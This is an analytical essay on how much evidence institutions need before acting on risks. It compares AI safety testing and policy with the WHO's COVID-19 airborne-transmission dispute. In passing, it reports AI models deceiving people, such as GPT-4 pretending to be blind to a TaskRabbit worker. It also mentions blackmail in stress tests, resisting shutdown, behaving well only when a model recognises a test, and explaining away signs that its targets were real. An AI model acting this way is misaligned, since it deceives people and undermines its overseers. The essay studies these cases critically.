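Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A scientist should demand much more confidence before declaring the drug safe, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers later called the chance of such mistakes "inductive risk".

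Under this argument, values can affect how much evidence a scientist requires, but not what the evidence shows. An AI company's wish to release a model is not evidence that the model is safe. But the company could legitimately accept somewhat weaker evidence of safety because of the losses from a delay, as long as it also considers the harm to other people if the model turned out to be unsafe.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, rejected the first step. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children or a vet might give to pet monkeys. A given probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch must apply one threshold to both uses, and the stricter one would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that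 scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to those who will act on it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, offers a more practical answer: include doubts about a probability in the probability itself. If a tester thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the chance of failure on the next run is 3%. The tester can also report how far new data would probably move that figure.

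The philosopher Heather Douglas raises a harder objection for Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She points out that scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Whoever receives the final probability cannot see or undo most of these choices.

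AI evaluations involve the same kind of choice. A grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will report a higher failure rate than a lenient one for the same AI model. MacGillivray wants analysts to try several methods, report how much the answer varies, and keep value judgements for a separate, explicit analysis of the decision. He also asks what authority scientists have to weigh social consequences on everyone else's behalf.

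An outside evaluator could follow much of this advice, for instance by publishing failure rates under both a strict and a lenient grader. It could not vary every choice it made, so Douglas is right that some value judgements would still affect the figures. But a safety team that tells its chief executive only that a model "passed" has already decided how much risk to accept, and Jeffrey's approach leaves far more of that decision to the people responsible for it.

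### A rule for taking precautions

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) offers the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for risk management, meaning that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses it to criticise a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He thinks the burden of proof in such a debate falls mainly on those who would dismiss the danger, because it would do much more harm if they were the ones who were wrong.

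Price's slogan leaves out what a precaution costs and how well it works. A simple rule includes both. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the precaution, and e the fraction of the loss that the precaution would remove. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the institution pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The precaution is worth taking when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

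p > C / (eL)

If the precaution imposes a burden of 1, the loss without it would be 50, and it prevents half of that loss, the threshold probability for acting is 1 / (0.5 × 50), or 4%. Changing one of these numbers at a time gives very different thresholds.

| Case | C | e | L | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 4% |
| Costly precaution | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 80% |
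| Precaution that costs more than it could save | 30 | 0.5 | 50 | Never worth taking |
| Precaution that barely works | 1 | 0.05 | 50 | 40% |
| Much larger loss | 1 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.04% |

The last row illustrates Price's principle with numbers. The costly precaution and the one that barely works show why a severe danger doesn't justify every measure against it. A health agency could reasonably recommend opening windows even if the probability of airborne spread were far too low to justify rebuilding every hospital's ventilation.

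Price discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in its booster rockets might fail in freezing weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its own engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the formula, a precaution that eliminated the risk would be worth up to a hundredth of the loss if NASA's engineers were right, but only up to a hundred-thousandth if its managers were. People who agree on the value of seven lives can therefore still disagree about delaying a launch, because they disagree about p.

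The rule becomes less useful when the possible loss is enormous. The threshold may then fall so low that nobody can tell a real probability from a guess, and almost any imaginable disaster would meet it. Price suggests a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could endanger the species, which is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, or one in 10 million. No existing test could show that an AI meets that limit. A low threshold is therefore a good reason to investigate a danger, which usually takes few resources, but justifying an expensive precaution still requires better estimates.

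### When to wait for better evidence

The formula assumes a choice between acting now and never acting, but an institution can often wait for a study. Suppose the probability in the original example is 10%. Acting now has an expected gain of 1.5, because the precaution costs 1 and has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 25. If a study would settle the question before any harm could occur, waiting would have an expected gain of 2.4, because the institution would take the precaution only if the danger were real. The institution should then wait, even though 10% is well above the 4% threshold.

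In this example, waiting loses its advantage if 36% or more of the loss would occur before the study's results were available. For a precaution costing only 0.1, the limit falls to 3.6%. Waiting therefore makes most sense when the precaution is expensive and the danger develops slowly.

These figures also depend on the institution bearing the whole burden of the precaution at the start. If the burden is spread over time and the institution can stop at any point, as with a filter on a chatbot's answers, it loses little by adopting the precaution now and dropping it if the study finds no danger.

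### What a clean test record can show

Developers often support a safety claim with a test in which nothing went wrong. But a model that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar uses. In general, the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

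*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to existing safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean record on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

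The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Tests of this size can detect common failures but are far too small to detect rare and catastrophic ones.

Kaur wrote the paper partly to defend safety tests against people who call them nearly worthless. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails once in 100 requests or once in 200. If it completes 520 prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio is about 14 in favour of the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If the tester is instead comparing one failure in 10,000 with one in 20,000, the same result gives a ratio of about 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

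Kaur also ties the number of tests to how bad a mistake would be, much as Rudner did with drugs and belt buckles. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. It should require a likelihood ratio of 100. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, it would need 915 prompts in a row without a failure. To distinguish 1 in 10,000 from half that rate, it would need about 92,000.

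All these figures are too favourable if the runs are not independent. Test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If 300 prompts come in groups of 25 with even a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry about as much information as 88 independent prompts. The lowest rate the test can rule out then rises from about 1% to about 3.4%.

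A mismatch between the tests and real use is more serious, because running more tests does not fix it. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This may be less of a problem than it looks, since the sets are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, and no large public collection of real attacks exists. Even so, a clean record puts no upper limit on how often a model could fail in situations the tests left out. Anthropic's tests had left out the kind of exercise in which Mythos 5 went wrong, so no number of clean runs on the others could have ruled out what it did. Clean runs also cannot rule out failures in real use by a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

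Skilled attackers can provide much better evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give the same ratio, if the question were whether a model fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. If the attack would also succeed against 85% of safe models, a failed attack gives a ratio of only 1.5. To learn these success rates, a team has to try its attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable unsafe models, but that almost none report how often their attacks succeed against them. If an expert sends a hundred messages, they count as one trial when each is based on the last reply.

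### Safeguards adopted before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The relevant threshold in its safety framework is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. But the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some related tasks and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The company added that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has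 crossed it.

The decision followed from how the framework assigns the burden of proof. Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards unless it had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. Hallett similarly recommended that hospital guidance cover every plausible route of transmission until evidence rules it out.

The safeguards were fairly cheap and easy to reverse. AI filters checked requests and answers for a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic reported that its computing costs rose moderately. It accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate work, and arranged exemptions for organisations it had vetted. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. Anthropic might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

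Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without claiming that the model was dangerous or waiting for proof that it was. However, it also wanted practice in running them before a later model needed them, so the decision does not show how low a probability of danger the company would act on. Anthropic gave no estimate of that probability.

OpenAI made a similar choice three months later. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. The company wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a precautionary approach. It had used almost the same words about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. This wording is honest but vague, because a company could lack definitive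 evidence whether it put the probability of such help at 5% or 70%. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the safeguards were proportionate to the risk. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices, discussed in a later section, can narrow the range.

Both companies released their models, so neither decision shows how they would handle a more expensive precaution. In another invented example, the possible loss is 50. Filters cost 1 and halve the loss, while postponing the release costs 4 and removes 90% of it. If the probability of the loss is 10%, the total expected cost is 5 for an unprotected release, 3.5 with filters and 4.5 with a delay, so filters are the best choice. Above 15%, delay is best. A company that only checks whether filters are better than nothing could miss that a delay is better still. Without at least a rough probability, nobody outside the company can check whether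 it did.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments disagree with one another and with researchers about how much evidence they need before regulating AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want a high standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. They also worried that the bill could unintentionally harm American competitiveness. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing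 computer systems.

These critics may not be making the mistake of using one threshold for everything. If a law would seriously slow a useful industry, C is large, so the threshold should be high. Marginal risk is also the right quantity for the formula, since a law about AI cannot prevent harm that would happen without AI.

A low threshold also produces false alarms, which do real harm. If an institution's probabilities are accurate, 24 of every 25 precautions it takes at a probability of 4% will prove unnecessary. The institution may have been right to take all 25, but each one costs money and perhaps damages its credibility. If false alarms made people ignore later warnings, and this doubled the total harm from each precaution, the threshold in the original example would rise from 4% to 8%. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing one is so dangerous,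 while criminal courts require strong proof because punishing an innocent person is so serious. An AI rule that requires a report is more like the emergency room case, and one that bans a product is more like the criminal case.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the chance of a catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They say policymakers should not act on such speculation. They are right that a precise figure would be unjustified. But declining to act is also a choice, and it is sensible only if the danger is unlikely enough or the precaution burdensome enough. Officials can test a decision against a range of probabilities, and if a measure is worth taking at both 1% and 20%, they don't need to know which is correct.

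Bengio and colleagues attribute the "evidence dilemma" to AI capabilities improving rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. In the earlier calculation, rapid progress weakens the case for waiting because more harm could happen before a study is finished, although the danger of entrenching a bad measure strengthens that case.

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to study. A government that waits for strong evidence under these conditions may wait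 a long time even if the danger is real.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that a demand for evidence can be insincere, but they were chosen because the danger turned out to be real, so they can't show how often such demands are mistaken. Evidence about AI can also lean towards alarm. Researchers design many experiments to provoke bad behaviour, and some alarming results have later had harmless explanations.

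Casper and colleagues base their proposed solution on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 measures includes registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

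This brings Casper and colleagues closer to their opponents than the tone of the debate suggests. One of their main targets is a 2024 article in which 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The article also called for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, all of which would produce evidence. Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no specific role in these and that its milestones were too vague to guide anyone. They also criticise five of the 17 researchers for not disclosing ties to industry, a fair complaint that doesn't affect the article's reasoning. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since made more specific proposals, such as incentives for testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. The remaining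 disagreement is mostly about which measures count as highly committal.

The formula partly supports Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. A reporting requirement is a much smaller burden than a ban, so a government could justify it at a much lower probability, and it may also improve later decisions. Some object that the 15 measures they propose would burden developers. Casper and colleagues point out that the largest companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Smaller companies may have made no such promises, so this is less reassuring for them. Opponents also fear that the information would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if it persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

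Process rules can still fail to produce useful evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US regulators, describes information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying large volumes of technically complex information. A regulator with too few experts to check thousands of pages may have to rely on the company's own interpretation of them.

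## Whose evidence counts

An institution must decide what to accept as evidence, as well as how much it needs. Gatekeeping means deciding which people, methods and kinds of evidence may count in a judgment. Journal editors do it when they reject a paper, health agencies when they appoint a committee, and AI companies when they choose which outsiders may test a model.

Institutions have good reasons to be selective about outside evidence. Many outside claims are wrong. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) strongly criticises the WHO's gatekeeping, but it also quotes the chair of a WHO expert group on a flawed modelling study that seemed to demonstrate airborne spread and was later withdrawn. Experts also have little time in an emergency, and hospitals need consistent advice because their staff cannot follow two sets of rules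 when scientists disagree.

Suppose a committee receives 200 outside proposals, four of which are right. A quick screening that rejects 95% of the wrong ones and a quarter of the right ones leaves about 13 to read, including three of the four right ones. This works very well if the screening's mistakes are scattered, but if all four right proposals come from the same profession and the committee screens by profession, it may reject all of them.

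### A sociological account of the COVID-19 dispute

Greenhalgh and colleagues think something like this happened to the aerosol scientists. They base their analysis on the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who saw science as a contest for standing as well as a search for truth.

| Bourdieu's term | In plain words | In the COVID-19 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Field | An area of social life with its own ranks and prizes | Science, health administration and politics |
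| Scientific capital | Standing that makes other people listen | Professorships, honours and committee seats |
| Doxa | Assumptions that insiders take for granted | Clinicians are the experts on how infections spread |
| Orthodoxy and heterodoxy | The accepted view and its challengers | The droplet model and the aerosol model |
| Illusio | The players' belief that their game and its rules are worth taking seriously | Confidence in clinical trials as the mark of good science |
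| Symbolic violence | Using status to make other people's views seem worthless | Dismissing critics because they were engineers |

In March and April 2021 the researchers collected public documents about the WHO, the UK, Canada and Japan, including guidelines, press conference transcripts, news reports and organisations' tweets. They followed references from one document to the next, and stopped when all three agreed that they knew each story in enough detail. They did not interview the officials or scientists involved.

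Researchers found that hospital clinicians trained in infectious diseases held most of the seats on the WHO's expert group, and that no aerosol scientist co-wrote its continually updated guideline. After the open letter of July 2020, one member of the group told a reporter that most signatories were "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies" who lacked a broad understanding of how diseases spread. The head of the group's secretariat asked in *Nature* why the theory of airborne spread came mainly from engineers and aerobiologists when most infection specialists thought differently.

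It is often sensible to trust specialists, and the specialists on how particles move through a room were the engineers, because that is a question about physics. The WHO's advisers treated the whole dispute as a medical one, and so assumed from the start that the experts were medical specialists.

In two of the cases, someone else judged the evidence. In Quebec, a nurses' union took its demand for respirators to a labour tribunal, which ruled for the nurses in March 2021 and accused one of the public health institute's experts of using fallacies. A group of 109 health professionals, most of them working in infectious diseases, then publicly disputed the ruling's science. In Japan, the government warned people on 9 March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation, while admitting that it did not yet know how much this would help. Its leading adviser, a virologist, had studied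 early clusters with a mathematician and found that a small share of patients caused about 80% of onward infections.

Greenhalgh and colleagues suggest that Japan was more open to aerosol science partly because it had no powerful group of infection specialists insisting on clinical trials. That is plausible, but Japan also had local health officers used to tracing tuberculosis, which everyone accepts is airborne. Japan's experience alone cannot show which mattered more.

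The microbiologist Ferric Fang, who reviewed the study for the journal, found it important but thought it relied too heavily on sociology to explain the dispute. He thought the infection specialists rejected the aerosol model because they sincerely believed their own knowledge was better and interpreted what they saw through an outdated theory, not because they were defending their status. He added that some of them changed their minds when new evidence arrived. The researchers replied that Bourdieu's theory also assumes sincere beliefs, but that an honest scientist whose standing depends on a belief will be slower to reconsider it.

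Both explanations predict much the same public documents, so the study cannot distinguish between them. A better test would compare specialists who wrote the droplet guidance with similarly trained specialists who did not. If standing matters, those who wrote the guidance should have changed their minds later than the others.

The study's second reviewer, Florence Villesèche, objected that the research question already contained its answer. Greenhalgh replied that the study started from the failure to accept airborne spread and was meant to explain how that failure came about. The study is therefore evidence about how a mistaken view can survive, but evidence that the view was mistaken has to come from other sources.

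Some of the people who wrote this analysis had also taken part in the dispute. The British case study centres on a letter from the Royal College of Nursing to the prime minister asking for better protective equipment, which Greenhalgh had advised on and signed. She also wrote a later article with a hospital doctor who had made a similar request to the health authorities in November 2020. *How Covid-19 spreads* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Tomlinson, 2022) includes declarations of this involvement from both of them. Her two co-authors on the 2021 study declared no such involvement. Taking sides matters in that study because the documents were picked by judgment instead of by a fixed rule, though it does not make the quotations less accurate.

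### Clinical trials, physics and outbreak studies

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that spread from the early 1990s, ranks studies by how well their design protects against error. Reviews of randomised trials usually come top, followed by single trials, then studies that observe patients without assigning their treatment, then reports of individual cases. Expert opinion and reasoning from laboratory science come near the bottom.

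Doctors had learned from past mistakes to put randomized trials first. In the 1980s many of them gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but when researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, more patients died on two of the drugs than on the placebo. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of, so a large difference in deaths probably comes from the treatment.

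In June 2020 the head of the WHO expert group's secretariat told a press conference that randomised trials were "the best type of evidence", and that they had shown no difference between kinds of face protection against influenza and other respiratory viruses. *Evolution of Understanding of COVID-19 Transmission* (Dancer, 2026), which is sympathetic to the aerosol scientists, reports that the WHO also wanted randomised trials to confirm that the virus was airborne. Such trials were impossible because researchers can assign nurses to different masks but cannot assign the route by which a virus infects them. Fang, who defends trials as the best way to test treatments, agrees that they are badly suited to finding out how a new disease spreads.

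The ranking of evidence can also distort the choice of precautions. Researchers can test handwashing by assigning people to do more of it, but a trial of ventilation has to alter whole buildings. Handwashing may then seem better supported only because it is easier to study. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Tomlinson argue that British policymakers relied on this ranking and neglected the "hierarchy of controls", a public health framework that covers changes to systems and environments, such as cleaner air, as well as changes in individual behaviour.

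Mechanistic evidence is evidence about how a cause produces its effect, such as measurements of how long particles stay in the air. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires both evidence that the outcome changes when the supposed cause does and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Knowing the mechanism also helps people apply a result elsewhere. A mask trial in a well-ventilated hospital is a poor guide to a stuffy ward unless someone knows how the virus spreads between people.

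The later analysis of the Skagit County choir outbreak combined both kinds of evidence. According to Dancer, the aerosol scientists reconstructed the seating plan and found cases throughout the room, without the cluster around the first patient that large drops should have produced. Only a handful of singers had used the toilets, and everyone had cleaned their hands on arrival. A model of the hall's ventilation then showed that inhaled virus could account for the number of cases. The two parts were more convincing together than either would have been alone, because the seating plan suggested that the virus had crossed the room and the model explained how it could have done so.

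Reasoning from mechanisms can also mislead, as it did with the heart drugs. The droplet model was a mechanism too, and its defenders did not hold it to the standard they set for the airborne model. In August 2020 members of the WHO's expert group published an article in favour of droplet and contact spread. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, it supported the droplet model with reports on one family, one hospital case in which air samples were negative, and one flight on which nobody caught the virus. These are case reports, which the ranking places near the bottom.

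The experts' uneven use of the evidence ranking did more damage than the ranking itself. A ranking shows which kinds of study are less likely to mislead on a particular question, but not how strongly a particular result favors one view over another. The 2022 trial of masks and respirators ranked high, but its inconclusive result gave little reason to prefer either view.

### Who controls the evidence about AI

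The aerosol scientists had no seats on the committees that mattered, but they could sample the air and study outbreaks. Outsiders who doubt a developer's account of an AI model often can't gather their own evidence, because the developer holds the model, the transcripts of its behaviour and its training data.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, because transcripts can contain users' private conversations and details of a dangerous capability could help criminals. But the company under examination usually decides what the examiners look for as well as what they see. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that under current safety frameworks the developer selects the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta's framework, for example, commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable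 levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

Singhal's larger argument is that blaming a model hides the human decisions behind its behavior. A model's judgment comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its guiding principles. Developers also draw the lines that the model must not cross. When it crosses one, people say that it has "gone rogue", as if it had acted alone, and the company changes the model without examining those decisions. Singhal uses the term "conscience fallacy" for the belief that a system is safe because its makers have put a conscience into its most visible part. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, judged by society's current values. By that definition, Singhal argues, developers provide something closer to security, because they enforce boundaries they chose themselves. He wants incident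 reports to cover who decided what, as well as what the model did.

The 2026 incidents partly support Singhal. Anthropic's decision to leave out training exercises that rewarded accepting failure probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, and a report that blamed only the model's recklessness would have missed that decision. But Singhal expects the model to be blamed, whereas in July Anthropic put most of the blame on a faulty test set-up. A company that controls the evidence can favour whichever explanation suits it, and that won't always be one that blames the model. The model itself also deserves attention, since most of the models in AISI's exercise left outsiders alone. Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary but leaves open how well they work.

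If developers control most of the evidence, independent checks on published claims matter more. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for such checks in ten papers on alignment. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine discussed their own limitations, and four reported worst-case results or tests against an adversary.

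This was a pilot for a larger study, and Navaie did all the coding himself, so we don't yet know whether another reader would have scored the papers the same way. Ten papers is also a small sample. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited an independent check, a random ten would include none about 6% of the time. Navaie's 95% confidence interval for that share runs from zero to 27.8%.

The measure probably misses some checks, because a paper that reports a new result can rarely cite a replication of it that comes later. The Google DeepMind researchers who tested the claim that AI models resist shutdown provided the kind of check Navaie wants, but a count based on the original report would not have found it. A follow-up search for replications of the same ten papers would be more informative. Still, the pilot shows that these papers reached their readers without any sign of an outside check.

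Some critics say that AI safety researchers have shut out safety engineering, a discipline that has studied accidents in aviation, nuclear power and industry for decades. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, accuse much of the AI safety field of treating AI as so new that safety has to be invented from scratch. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) Their central lesson is that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and deadlines. A system can fail even when every part works as its designers intended, so a model's high score on a safety test does not establish that the product built around it is safe.

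Kroll and colleagues also describe how organisations keep out bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Appointing an official critic is not enough to prevent this. In experiments on teams, an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues could tell that the dissent was only a procedure. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Ideally the organisation agrees in advance which concerns will stop a project, so that it does not reargue the point each time.

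Their case is convincing on organisations and weaker on AI models. They also act as gatekeepers when they reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself and about hypothetical future systems, partly because such questions draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems. An unsealed test environment contributed to Anthropic's incidents, as a safety engineer would expect, but so did Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that its targets were real, which investigators could discover only through experiments on the model. A team that admitted only one kind of expertise would probably have missed one of these causes.

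### The critique of research on AI scheming

Researchers inside the field have also accused one another of weak standards. An AI model is "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at AISI, compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It gives the example of Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Admirers took this as creative use of language, but she might simply have signed for the water and then for the bird.

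Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that apes could learn language. He then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

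Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** In a famous story about GPT-4, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the website on the model's behalf.
- **Missing controls.** Many studies show only that a model sometimes misbehaves. Since its answers vary at random, occasional bad behaviour is not evidence of a hidden goal unless it becomes more common in conditions where such a goal would matter.
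- **Vague theory.** Researchers have a definition of scheming but no agreed account of what would count as evidence for it.
- **Language about minds.** Reports say that models "understand" or are "willing" when the models may be playing a part. An actor who plays a gangster is not therefore a criminal.

They do not deny that AI systems might scheme, and say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

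How much these weaknesses matter depends on what an experiment is for. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because researchers can get almost any behaviour by asking for it. They matter less for showing that a model is capable of something, provided the behaviour is too complicated to be an accident. One clear violation is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. The blackmail experiments served this last purpose. Researchers designed them as stress tests that left the model few other options, so the blackmail rate is not a forecast of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

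The complaint about language is harder to accept in full. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so researchers can hardly study deception without attributing something like beliefs to the model. Even if a model is playing a role, that role matters when users encounter it every day. But a phrase like "the model wanted to survive" also suggests an explanation, and researchers had not yet distinguished it from other possible explanations for the results of the shutdown experiments.

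Criticising a finding for missing evidence raises standards when someone can supply that evidence. The DeepMind researchers supplied some of it by changing the instructions and counting again, but the WHO's reported demand for randomised trials of the route of transmission could only delay a decision. A developer that dismisses an outsider's finding for lack of controls, but refuses the access needed to run them, makes its own position impossible to challenge.

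The standard also has to apply to reassuring claims. Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought shows what a model is really thinking. This is an equally good reason for caution when a model writes that it must avoid being shut down and when it writes that its target is only a simulation, a claim Anthropic initially accepted in July 2026. A critic who raises the doubt only about the shutdown statement is filtering out warnings.

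An anecdote can be too weak to support a published conclusion and still be a good reason to investigate. Anthropic's first three incidents were anecdotes, with no control group or failure rate, but they revealed behaviour that its standard tests had missed.

### How much scientists should share

Everything so far suggests that institutions should let more evidence in. Some mathematical models of scientific communities complicate this, because they show that a community can learn too quickly from its own members. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known results in 2007 and 2010, adapting a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A simple version works like this:

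1. Doctors choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse.
2. Each doctor starts with an opinion and uses whichever treatment seems better.
3. Doctors who try the new treatment see how their patients do, and tell the colleagues they are connected to.
4. Everyone updates their opinion by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

If a new treatment is better than the old one but early results happen to be bad, and every doctor hears of them, the whole community may abandon it for good, because no one learns anything more about it once everyone has stopped using it. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which each scientist talked only to two neighbours settled on the better option more often than communities in which everyone talked to everyone, but they took longer.

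An invented example with two doctors shows why. The old treatment works for 50% of patients. The new one works for either 60% or 40%. Both doctors are 70% confident that it works for 60%, and they are right. Each tries it on ten patients. If they pool their results, both will give up on the new treatment when eight or fewer of the 20 patients recover. If they work apart, each will give up on it when three or fewer of their own ten recover.

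| | Pooling results | Working apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both give up after one round | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Confidence in the new treatment after typical results | 92% | 84% |

When the doctors work separately, there is about a 10% chance that exactly one of them gives up. The other carries on and can later report better results. But each doctor learns from half as many patients.

Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. If researchers had been less closely connected, some might have kept working on the theory in the meantime. The separation between aerosol science and hospital medicine may have had a similar benefit, since it preserved an alternative to the droplet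 model, but it also left hospital specialists largely unaware of that alternative when they needed it.

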